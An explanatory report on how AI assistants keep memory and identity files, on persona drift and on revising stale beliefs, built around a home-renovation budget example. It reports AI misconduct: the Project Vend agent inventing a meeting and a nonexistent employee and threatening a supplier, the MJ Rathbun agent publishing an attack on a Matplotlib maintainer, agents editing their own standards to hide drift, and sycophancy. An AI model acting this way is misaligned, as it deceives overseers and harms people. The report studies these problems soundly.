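The service also has a consolidation process, called a dream, which has been available since 6 May as a research preview. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that it is needed because agents write small notes as they go, and after many sessions a store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. A dream reads the store together with transcripts of past sessions and produces a new store, merging duplicates, replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding new insights.

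Taking the latest value is a sensible default for a moved deadline, but it can go wrong when an old mistake returns. Suppose the assistant corrects the budget to $60,000 in week seven, then copies $70,000 from an old kitchen note in week eight. The latest entry is now wrong. A dream also reads the transcripts, so it might find the owner's correction and keep $60,000. To do so, it has to give her statement from week seven more weight than the assistant's note from week eight, even though the note is more recent.

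A dream writes a new store and leaves the original untouched, so a developer can compare the two and throw the new one away. This is much better than editing the only copy in the background, but it still needs a reviewer who has time to read both stores and knows enough to spot an invented insight. Keeping a full history also reduces privacy, since a user who deletes a line about her health probably doesn't want an old version of it to remain.

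### Gemini and the user's existing accounts

Google's Gemini can personalise answers using material that already exists. Its Personal Intelligence feature draws on Gmail, Google Photos, Search history and YouTube, and according to Kumari's *AI memory explained*, users choose which of these services to connect. Apple is taking a similar approach with messages, emails and photos.

Much of this material comes from someone other than the assistant, so it can contradict the assistant's arithmetic. For example, the owner may have told her sister in an old email that she had $60,000 in all, including the reserve. Inboxes also contain expired quotes, advertising, and messages from contractors who want her budget to be bigger. The assistant has to judge which of these reflect what she wants.

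| System | Who writes | Format | Loading | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude memory tool | Claude, through the developer's application | Text files | Directory listing first, then files on demand | Edits replace the old text unless the developer keeps copies |
| CLAUDE.md | Mainly the user | Text files | Main files in full at the start | The user edits, or asks Claude to |
| Claude Code auto memory | Claude, during work | Text files with an index | Up to 200 lines or 25 KB of the index at the start, the rest on demand | Claude or the user edits in place |
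| Claude app | Claude, during the chat | Short files by topic | Claude reads entries during conversations | Claude or the user edits entries |
| Managed Agents | The agent, during work; dreams, afterwards | Text files | Store description first, then files through the agent's tools | Edits keep every old version; dreams produce a new store |
| ChatGPT | Mainly a background process | Prose profile by category | The software supplies context to new chats | The process revises the profile as chats and time go by |
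| Gemini Personal Intelligence | The user and the people who write to her | Emails, photos, search history, YouTube activity | Gemini draws on connected services for its answers | The material grows as she uses those services |

### What the developers' tests measure

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported an internal test on search tasks with many steps. Combining the memory tool with context editing, which clears old tool results from the context window, improved performance by 39% over a baseline with neither. Context editing alone improved it by 29%.

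So most of the gain came from removing text from the window. Adding the memory tool raised performance by about 8% over context editing alone (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). These gains are relative and no baseline is stated, so a 39% rise could mean going from a score of 20 to about 28, or from 60 to about 83. The result supports using a memory tool for long searches, but we can learn little from it about an assistant that relies on the same notes for months. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* credits memory with making document checks 30% faster, which is encouraging but only measures speed.

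OpenAI's tests are closer to everyday use. One gives ChatGPT a prompt that it can answer well only by recalling a fact about the user, such as which camera she owns. Another tests whether it follows her preferences, for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The last uses prompts for which the passage of time changes the right answer. The Decoder gives the scores from the company's charts:

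| Test | Earlier score | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying facts forward | 41.5% in 2024, 67.9% in 2025 | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 52.2% in 2025 | 75.1% |

These large improvements suggest that background consolidation addresses a weakness of saved memories, but ChatGPT still failed about one in four time-sensitive prompts. The scores combine every step from writing an entry to using it, so they don't show which step failed.

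Both companies' tests score what the assistant does, not whether its stored entries are true. Suppose the renovation assistant's record wrongly gives the owner's budget as $70,000. A tester asks for a kitchen within the budget, and the assistant recommends one that suits $70,000. It passes if the tester's answer key comes from the record and fails if the key comes from what the owner originally said. Even then, the score doesn't distinguish a false entry from forgetting. The score also covers only the facts the tester thought to ask about. Measuring the record itself would mean checking a sample of real entries against the people or documents they came from and counting how many are false.

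The test of staying current comes closest, because an outdated entry is false. But it covers entries that became false over time, and the $70,000 was already wrong when the assistant wrote it down.

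## Can a record keep an assistant's identity and conduct steady?

The owner can settle a question about her budget by checking her bank account. She has no comparable source for whether the assistant still states bad news plainly, so she needs a written standard to compare it with. An identity file can supply one. The renovation assistant's file might be as short as this:

```
Role: manage the renovation for the owner
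Character: polite and brief; states bad news plainly
Rule: ask before committing the owner to anything above $1,000
```

A written record can keep an assistant steady only if it continues to influence the model throughout a long session and nobody changes it without good reason.

### How an identity file works

OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, spreads this material over several text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, `SOUL.md` holds the agent's persona, boundaries and tone, `AGENTS.md` holds its operating instructions, and `USER.md` holds a profile of the user. On the first turn of each new session, the software copies these files into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. It shortens large files and marks the cut, so a rule in the missing part has no effect unless the model opens the full file.

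When a file is loaded also determines when an edit to it takes effect. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a guide to the company's Hermes agent, describes memory files that the software copies into the system prompt once, at the start of a session. If the agent saves a note halfway through, the note goes to disk, but the system prompt doesn't change. A strange idea saved during one conversation therefore can't alter that conversation's system prompt, although it may appear in the next one's.

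Tim Kellogg gave more thought than most to what should always be loaded when he built Strix, a Claude-based assistant that helps him manage tasks with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). Strix, in *Memory Architecture for a Synthetic Being*, sets out the design in a post written in the assistant's own voice. It has three tiers:

- **Core:** the assistant's name, values, style and operating rules, along with Kellogg's background and habits. The software loads all of it every time.
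- **Indices:** short lists of what the assistant has stored and where. The software always loads these too.
- **Files:** research, journals, task lists and other details, which the model opens when it needs them.

The reasons are mostly practical. The context window holds about 200,000 tokens, far less than the assistant has stored. The assistant's character should stay the same whatever the conversation is about, so the core can't depend on a search finding it. The indices are always present because the model won't open a file that isn't mentioned in its context. Keeping the details outside the window lets them grow without limit. In the renovation, the $1,000 rule would belong in the core, an index would list the electrician's file, and that file would contain his licence number.

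Strix also keeps old versions of its core and files. The core is in an append-only store, and Git, a version-control system, keeps a dated history of the files. Kellogg can compare this month's core with last month's.

But a stable core did not guarantee stable conduct. On 25 December 2025, Kellogg raised the assistant's usage limits and told it to do whatever it liked. It then spent thirty check-ins in a row only updating the date in one file. Kellogg ended the stall by giving it a specific job, and it produced 11 pieces of research in the next 12 hours. The core loads in every conversation, so its values and rules were presumably in the assistant's context window throughout. This is a single episode, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a description of character leaves open what the assistant should do next.

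### How character changes in a long session

One explanation for an identity file's loss of influence is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it produces the next word. In each attention step, the weights add up to one. If a model spread them evenly, a 500-token identity file would get 25% of the weight in a 2,000-token conversation and 0.5% in a 100,000-token one. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so these figures only illustrate the direction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a proposed remedy that guarantees the opening instructions a minimum share, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

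Training might have the same effect. Developers reward models for agreeable replies, which could gradually soften a character that is supposed to be blunt about a damp wall.

However, users can show the model the text again. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models played a student with ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. A falling score meant the model was showing less of the assigned character.

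| What the model received during the conversation | First score | Last score | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description again, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instruction aimed at current lapses | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The original description stayed in the system prompt throughout, so keeping it in context was not enough to prevent drift. Repeating it in full helped somewhat more than a reminder to follow it. Waiting for signs of drift before stepping in worked no better overall than doing so on a fixed schedule.

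A separate model wrote the targeted instructions, which were two to four sentences on what to correct. It worked from the description, the last four messages, and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its starting rating. Most of the drop that remained in this group came before the first correction, since scores fell by about six points between the fourth and eighth messages.

That 87% needs some caution because the model writing the corrections worked from the same 18 items that determined the score. The models were also playing a character far from their usual one, and an assistant told to be polite and brief has less room to drift. Even so, the result suggests that someone could compare an assistant's recent conduct with its identity file and name the lapse ("you described the damp as minor, but the surveyor called it serious"), which is likely to help more than pasting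 in the whole file again.

*ContextEcho* studied 57 real work sessions from 29 people who had used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, mostly for programming. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy a personal question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the work. A model judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, the same model answered after meaningless filler of the same length.

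The filler separates the effect of length from the effect of content. If a long context alone weakened the trained character, the filler should have weakened it as much as the real session did, but it did not. In the main comparison, which gave 23 models the transcript of one Claude Code session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text. Transcripts from unrelated sessions had a similar effect to the model's "own" session. In the larger collection, drift was already present at the earliest checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards, which doesn't fit a simple explanation of gradual dilution.

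The size of the effect is much less certain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge scored Claude Sonnet 5 0.165 points lower after real work, but when four other judges also scored the answers, their averages disagreed on the direction of the change. Measures that need no judge, such as how often replies contained hedging, still showed a shift. Naming Python as a favourite language is a minor lapse. The more practical problems were that some models ignored an instruction to return a single command with no introduction, or produced much longer answers.

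Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 compactions. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored nearly every model's score, but it stated that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which comes close to giving it the answers to the test. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted, so *ContextEcho* treats it as a general reset.

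The subject of a conversation also seems to affect drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured a model's internal activity along a direction associated with its usual assistant character. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations on each kind of topic, each up to 15 turns long. Qwen 3 32B, an open model, stayed close to that character in conversations about coding and writing but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This doesn't contradict *ContextEcho*, whose sessions were much longer and whose questions were about the model itself. The owner's assistant may be more likely to drift in one conversation about how the renovation is straining her marriage than over a hundred messages about tiles.

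### Guidance that the assistant has but doesn't follow

Those experiments measured how models talk, while *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) is about what they do, such as claiming to have checked something or inventing an earlier agreement. Wang argues that assistants often fail to act on guidance the software has already loaded, and proposes a detector that runs alongside Claude Code and similar assistants without needing access to the model's weights.

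The detector works from two lists of short sentences, which Wang calls anchors. One list describes good conduct and the other describes known mistakes. The software converts each anchor and each new message from the user into embeddings, finds the three closest anchors on each list, and subtracts one average similarity from the other:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity to good conduct} - \text{similarity to known mistakes}$$

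Suppose the owner writes, "Just book the delivery, I'm sure it's fine." The closest good anchors, such as "I ask the owner before I book anything above $1,000", have similarities of 0.44, 0.41 and 0.38. The closest bad anchors, such as "I book it because she always approves", have similarities of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.45. The score is the average for the good anchors minus the average for the bad ones, or 0.41 − 0.48 = −0.07. This is below Wang's threshold of −0.032, so the software adds a warning and the matching anchors to the model's context.

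The detector therefore examines the user's message and never compares the assistant's reply with the stored description. It can warn that a request could lead to a known mistake. But if the owner only asks how the delivery is going, and the assistant books it without permission, the owner's message may contain nothing for the detector to flag.

Wang measures accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen good message scores higher than a randomly chosen risky one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Anchors written as maxims, such as "verify before claiming done", scored 0.51 on 100 invented messages. Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of specific actions raised the score to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it to 0.84. The final score of 0.92 came after Wang added anchors based on mistakes in that test, so it overstates how well the detector would do on new messages. The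 abstract gives 0.83 for messages from real sessions, but Wang writes in the evaluation section that those results are still to come.

A warning is useful only if the assistant responds to it. Wang gave six models 20 risky requests each, with and without the warning, and another model scored their replies from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.830 to 0.840, which could easily be chance. Resistance to invented agreements improved from 0.800 to 0.871, the only significant change among four measures. If the warning had no effect, four independent measures would still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. The models already did well without the warning, so they had little room to improve. Wang also tested only single requests, which leaves the main claim about long sessions largely untested.

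### When the notes describe a meeting that never happened

In a longer experiment in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and try to make a profit. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, had note-taking tools because its full history would not fit in the context window.

Claudius had trouble sticking to its task. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the weakness was there from the start and is only partly a case of drift, but writing down the aim did not overcome it.

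Claudius's account of what it was also changed. On 31 March, it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another supplier, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model can't do that, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

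Claudius's notes then described a meeting with the security team that never took place. According to the notes, someone had modified Claudius as an April Fool's joke to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the confused employees and went back to running the shop.

It's unclear whether the false note helped. The confusion ended at about the same time, but Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered. The note would still have been a poor basis for any later check of Claudius's identity. If Claudius had read it in a future session, it would have found a neat explanation of the strange behaviour, and only people who knew that the meeting never happened could have corrected it.

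### Who may change the identity file?

If the developer keeps the file fixed, the same text applies to everyone, the developer can test it before release, and no single conversation can alter it. But a fixed file can't adapt to individual owners, so one who wants blunter warnings about the damp would have to repeat that request in every session or store it somewhere else.

Letting the user edit the file solves this, and she has the authority to change her own rules. But she may not foresee how a line will affect the assistant's conduct. For example, "Don't bother me with small things" seems harmless, but the assistant may later have to decide whether a $1,400 delivery is small.

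The argument for letting the assistant edit the record is that the assistant sees far more of its own work than anyone else does. An agent that notices its own faults could save its user a great deal of supervision. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes an agent called Max that read a mathematical paper on honesty, applied it to its own past behaviour, and modified itself. Goertzel, who helped to build the system, was impressed, but an outsider would want to see whether Max's conduct improved.

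An assistant that can edit its own record can change the standard to match behaviour that has already drifted. Suppose it has begun to soften its warnings, notices that the owner seems happier, and changes "states bad news plainly" to "shares bad news gently". Anyone who then checks its conduct against the current version of the file will find no drift.

An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun made this problem public in February 2026. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent proposed a minor speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February, called the project a social experiment,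 and published the agent's character file.

Shambaugh reproduces the file in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog). The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes an instruction to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down." Its "only real rule" is not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. Near the end, it includes an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and a request to tell the user about any change. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file looked, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

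Whether this was drift depends on who wrote the combative lines. If the operator wrote them, the agent's conduct had stayed fairly close to its description, and the description was the problem. If the agent added them over time, both its character and the file had drifted. The spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote some of the lines, but others read like a model's writing. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" had appeared. A dated history like Strix's might have settled the question.

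Shambaugh considers it 75% likely that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% likely that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% likely that there was no agent at all. In the first case, he suspects a mixture of lines from the operator and edits by the agent. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target, but he sets out the evidence on each side. The operator admits to supervising very little and giving replies such as "you respond, dont ask me".

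A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant propose changes to its character, let the user accept or reject them, and keep the approved earlier versions where the assistant can't alter them. Ding and colleagues distinguish what an entry may authorise from whether anyone may revise it. That distinction fits this case well, because the $1,000 rule can be locked while the assistant stays free to note that the owner prefers short messages.

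### Does the character lie in the text or in the weights?

Some builders believe an identity file preserves the assistant itself. According to the Strix post, a fresh copy of Claude given the same stored text would become recognisably the same assistant. *SOUL.md & Agent Personas*, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, goes further and claims that personality, values and rules survive a change of model.

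The opposing view is based on the fact that any description leaves a lot out. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that the "assistant" is an underspecified fictional character, which a model fills in with patterns from its training. On this account, when two models talk with no person involved, their character settles into whatever training reinforced most. An identity file can include the instruction "polite and brief", but the model's weights determine how it interprets politeness and how it responds when politeness conflicts with plain speaking.

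The two positions are partly about different things. A file can carry a name, a rule or a preference from one model to another. It is harder to show that two models with the same file will behave alike in situations the file doesn't mention.

The available comparisons give that claim only limited support. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* gave four models the same descriptions, but its main results average across the models, so they show that reminders help but not how similar the four characters were. *ContextEcho* gave many models the same text, though it was a session transcript rather than an identity file. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower after the transcript than after filler, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing. How much an assistant drifts therefore depends heavily on the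 model, even among models from the same company.

MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies under one character file, which might have provided a natural experiment. But the public evidence covers only what the agent did on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code, and doesn't show which model wrote the attack.

If the developer replaces her assistant's model in month four, the owner could run a small test. She could save a few exchanges from the early weeks, including the first warning about the damp wall, and then give the new model the same file and surveyor's report. If its warning is noticeably softer than the first, the file has not kept the assistant as plain-spoken as it was.

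## Can a record keep beliefs accurate as well as consistent?

The owner wants the assistant to keep speaking plainly when the model changes, but she doesn't want its beliefs to stay fixed. After her loan in week nine, an assistant that kept using the $60,000 figure would be consistent but wrong by $15,000.

A record that keeps beliefs stable also preserves outdated ones. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary from months ago can override new evidence simply because the search ranks it higher. The record therefore has to help the assistant recognise when a belief should change, and which other beliefs should change with it.

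### An entry built for revision

"Total budget: $70,000" gives a later reader only a number. A more useful entry has five parts: the claim, the evidence for it, the dates when it holds, how confident the assistant is, and what would overturn it. The budget entry would then develop like this:

| | Week 2 | Week 7 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The owner can spend $70,000 | The owner can spend $60,000 | The owner can spend $75,000 |
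| Evidence | Owner: "$60,000 in all, including a $10,000 reserve"; the assistant added the figures | The owner's correction, which matches her message from week 2 | The owner's message after she took out a loan |
| Holds | From the start | From the start | From week 9 |
| Confidence | Medium, because the assistant did the sum | High, because the owner gave the total | High, because the owner gave the total |
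| Would overturn it | The owner gives another total | The owner changes her limit, for example by borrowing | The loan falls through |

The mistake is visible in the week-two version, since "$60,000 in all" doesn't lead to $70,000. The format wouldn't have prevented the wrong sum, but the owner could find the error without opening any other document.

The last row gives the software something to search for. When an email about a loan arrives in week nine, it matches an event that the budget entry lists. But the assistant can only list events it foresees, so an entry may be out of date even if nothing has matched it.

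A confidence score is more useful with a reason attached. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) objects to scores without reasons because the system can't reconstruct why a score dropped. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) also recommends keeping unresolved checks alongside the claim. For example, after the correction in week seven, the budget entry could include "kitchen choice not yet reconsidered" until someone reconsiders it.

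*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, a research system that comes close to this format. Each entry has a value, a time period, any conditions, the evidence and a confidence level. It also has a status, such as current, stale, uncertain or historical, and the assistant may state only current entries as facts. Replaced entries stay in the store because, as *PACMI* (2026) notes, they are still the right answers to questions about the past.

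### When one entry falls

When the assistant corrected the budget file in week seven, it left the line about the premium kitchen unchanged. A dependency record addresses this by listing the entries each conclusion is based on.

The idea goes back to the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979. According to *PACMI*, such a system stores a justification for each belief, and when a justification loses its support, the system relabels the beliefs that depend on it. Three entries from the renovation show how this works:

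1. The owner can spend $70,000 (rests on the assistant's sum).
2. The premium kitchen fits the budget (rests on entry 1).
3. The owner is comfortable with premium finishes (rests on entry 2).

When the owner corrects the sum, entry 1 loses its support. The system follows the link to entry 2, finds no other reason to believe it, and withdraws it. It then withdraws entry 3 in the same way, so nobody has to remember in week seven that a guess about her taste came from an arithmetic mistake. If she had also said in week five that she loved the marble worktops in the showroom, entry 3 would have had independent support and could have stayed.

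A withdrawn conclusion may still be true. The premium kitchen might also fit a $60,000 budget, and the assistant has to work that out again. A 1986 variant by Johan de Kleer records which set of assumptions each conclusion needs, so it can keep several scenarios at once. While the bank was considering the loan, the assistant could have kept one plan for $60,000 and another for $75,000.

These early systems were given their dependencies, whereas an assistant has to infer them from conversation. Two statements can share a topic without one depending on the other. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a travel itinerary, which still holds after a later chat about trains but may not after a change of destination. StateGraph tests each possible link by checking whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise no longer did and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, and no independent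 support has turned up since, the software withdraws the conclusion. If the premise contributed only part of the support, the software marks the conclusion as uncertain.

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases they wrote themselves. It beat an earlier system at picking the right entries to revise, by 6.9 points for conclusions one step from the change and by 26.0 points for those at least three steps away. The test is small, but the pattern is plausible because distant conclusions often share no words with the fact that changed.

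*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports a much larger simulation in which an agent checked and published software over long chats. In one chat, a library passed its check because a component it used had passed, and the component had passed because its signing key was valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentioned that the key was no longer valid, and six sessions after that asked the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory still contained a note, accurate when written, that the library had passed. Nothing linked the note to the key, and the agent published the library.

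The agent published 62% of the items whose fault lay further up such a chain when its memory held separate facts, and 0.3% when it used the team's own system, Tether. When the agent reaches a verdict, Tether records what the verdict depends on while the evidence is still in the context window. Before the agent reads that verdict later, Tether follows the links through the whole store and presents the verdict as unsettled if anything it depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed. With Tether, the agent needed 37% fewer checks than one that verified everything. Discarding every verdict after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

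Those results depend on the user stating the links in the same session as the verdict. The agent published 9.4% of the faulty items when the user stated the links in an earlier session, and 22.1% when the user stated them afterwards. Across all the timings, it published 1 of the 370 faulty items whose chain was complete and 40 of the 81 with a link missing. Wang and colleagues conclude that if links may be missing, an agent that must not fail even once should still check everything. In the renovation, the best time to link the kitchen to the budget is week six, when the assistant can see both.

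### Formal rules for changing a belief

Dependency links identify which beliefs to reconsider, while a branch of logic called belief revision deals with what a reasoner should believe after receiving new information. Its best-known rules date from 1985 and are called AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Under these rules, roughly, the reasoner should accept the new information, avoid contradicting itself, and give up no more of its existing beliefs than it has to.

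Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, applies these rules to Kumiho, his company's memory system for agents. Kumiho never overwrites an entry. If a client who liked warm colours now prefers cool ones, it adds a new version, links it to the old one, and moves a marker that shows which is current. It can then follow the dependency links to list the decisions that were based on the old preference. Park proves that these operations satisfy the basic AGM rules, though only for a deliberately simple logic of separate facts, and leaves open whether they satisfy two further rules. Kumiho also followed the rules in all 49 of his automated test scenarios.

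But a record can follow these rules and still be wrong. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the criticism that AGM defers completely to new information. Suppose a contractor emails to say that the owner will now spend $90,000. A revision under the AGM rules would accept the figure and remove whatever contradicted it. Someone has to decide beforehand that a contractor's word isn't enough. Park attributes Kumiho's 97.5% score on declining trick questions to a store that contains no fabricated information, but whether the store contains any depends on what the assistant wrote there, and the $70,000 figure could have stayed in such a store for months.

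According to the survey, the original AGM rules also don't specify how one revision should depend on earlier ones. If the owner's loan falls through, removing the $75,000 limit doesn't by itself bring back the $60,000 one. Keeping old versions helps because the assistant can look up her limit before the loan and ask whether it applies again.

### Do models notice that an entry is out of date?

Dependency links and revision rules have no effect until the assistant recognises that something has changed, and people often don't announce the change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who enjoys cycling to work every day and months later mentions breaking a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's next suggestion for the commute.

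*STALE* contains 400 such scenarios, which a language model drafted and human experts reviewed. The researchers buried the old and new messages in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens, filled out with unrelated conversations. In half the scenarios, both messages concern the same fact, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the rest, a change in one fact undermines another, like the broken leg. Each scenario has three questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best results of any model tested without an added memory system:

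| Type of question | Example | Same fact | Knock-on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Makes a practical request | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

The six scores average 55.2%, which is very likely the result Chen and colleagues cite when they put the best models near 55% at noticing an invalidated memory. The individual scores differ widely, however. Gemini usually recognised the change when asked about it, but usually went along with questions that assumed the old fact was still true. The owner could easily ask such a question in week eight, for instance "Since the premium kitchen fits, which tiles go with it?"

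Some of the knock-on cases are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is expected to conclude that the user has moved away. The user could be on a trip, so a model that kept the old address wouldn't clearly be wrong. Models released since the test may also do better.

Adding a memory system helped little. LightMem, the best of five existing systems, scored 17.8% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. When a new message arrived, LightMem's search found the conflicting old entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating. When a question assumed the old fact, the answer was wrong 99% of the time, even though the search had retrieved the new evidence.

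Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMem that settles such conflicts as new information arrives. It looks for entries the change could affect, including those on other subjects, and decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or mark it unknown. The model is then given only current entries on which to base its answer. With GPT-4o-mini, the overall score rose to 68.0%, and the two scores on questions that assumed the old fact rose from zero to 78% and 75%. On practical requests it scored only 32% and 43%, less than Gemini scored unaided. The same team designed the test, so the prototype might do worse on other tests.

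*MEME* (2026), a separate test of dependencies, also suggests revising entries early. Most of the memory systems it examined stored both the dependency and the change, but failed to retrieve the change or use it. The largest improvement came from Claude Opus 4.7 with file storage, because the model wrote the updated conclusion to its files as soon as the change arrived.

But Tether did better when it worked out the consequences again at each reading. When it saved its withdrawals in the store instead, the share of faulty items the agent published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%, because later rounds of note-taking left more failed items marked as sound. The difference may come from the tasks, since a later reader can use a replacement value but can easily misread a verdict marked "unsettled". Either way, an inferred change needs a label that distinguishes it from something the user said.

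### When an entry conflicts with training

The record may also contradict what a model learned in training. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models numbered statements and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. For example, an early statement correctly says that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, but a later one says that Thomas Kyd did, so the right answer under the test's rules is Kyd.

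The researchers built two sets of four statements for each of 74 questions. One set contained the latest answer and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated answer. With this replacement, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fell from 100% to 44.6% correct, and the larger Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In every error, the model gave the outdated answer, although the set also contained the latest one.

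This is a good reason to leave replaced entries out of the context window unless the question is about the past. The reason for the models' errors is less clear. The outdated answers often matched what the models had learned in training, so they may have preferred the familiar answer regardless of the order of the entries. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest using invented names to separate the two explanations. Both models come from the same family, and stronger models might not have the problem.

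Chen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of prior knowledge. They tested models on 36 real facts, such as the capitals of countries, using stores in which every retrieved entry on a fact was false. Models repeated the false answer 71.1% of the time for the third of the facts they had known least well, and 41.1% of the time for the third they had known best. Prior knowledge gives a model a basis for doubting the record, but it wasn't enough for models to reject the false answers reliably.

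The model has no such protection for the owner's budget, or for most entries about a person or a house, because those facts were not in its training data. Where the model does have relevant knowledge, it may trust that knowledge too much. If the surveyor measured an unusually low ceiling, an assistant that assumes the standard height could order doors that don't fit. Local building rules may also have changed since training. The assistant should therefore weigh the evidence in the entry, since a surveyor's measurement of this house is better evidence than an average over millions of others.

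### Opinions and the pull towards agreement

Opinions change too, and no bank statement can settle what someone thinks. In BeliefShift, the test of simulated users whose views develop over 10 to 50 sessions, Myakala and colleagues asked models to estimate a user's opinions from the current session. They then asked again, adding the five most relevant earlier sessions. The three strongest models overall had these scores, first without and then with the earlier sessions:

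| Model | Follows justified changes | Resists unjustified changes | Responds to evidence more than pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.51 → 0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.44 → 0.58 |

Across all seven models, the earlier sessions raised the first score by 0.09 on average and the second by about 0.01. Myakala and colleagues conclude that seeing earlier sessions helps a model follow people's changes of mind but doesn't stop drift.

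The published formula for the second score casts doubt on that conclusion. The score is one minus the similarity between the direction the model's estimate moved and the direction the user's opinion actually moved. If the user's opinion didn't change, the similarity is zero and the model gets full marks whatever it did. If the opinion changed a little and the model followed it correctly, the score falls. Part of the reported trade-off between adapting and resisting could therefore come from the formula.

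The third score, which is easier to interpret, is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model changed its estimate, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. It rose for all seven models when they saw the earlier sessions. On this score, the results are mildly encouraging for keeping a record, although the models are old and the score doesn't measure whether each change was correct.

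A record of someone's opinions could also make the assistant more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users regardless of the facts. Myakala and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues linking sycophancy to training on human ratings. They describe a loop in which the assistant echoes a user's view, the user becomes surer of it, and the next session starts from the stronger view. They also claim that current products do this. BeliefShift can't show that this happens, because the models only estimated opinions from finished transcripts, with no user present to be swayed.

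The renovation example still illustrates the risk. Suppose the owner says in week three that the surveyor is exaggerating about the damp, and the assistant stores "the damp is minor". In week eleven she asks which job to do first, without mentioning her view. The software loads the entry anyway, and the assistant puts the damp wall last.

A tester could measure this effect by asking the same neutral question with and without the opinion in the context window and comparing the answers with the surveyor's report. As a remedy, Myakala and colleagues propose training that would penalise a model for changing its beliefs without evidence and reward it for revising them when evidence arrives, but they haven't tested it.

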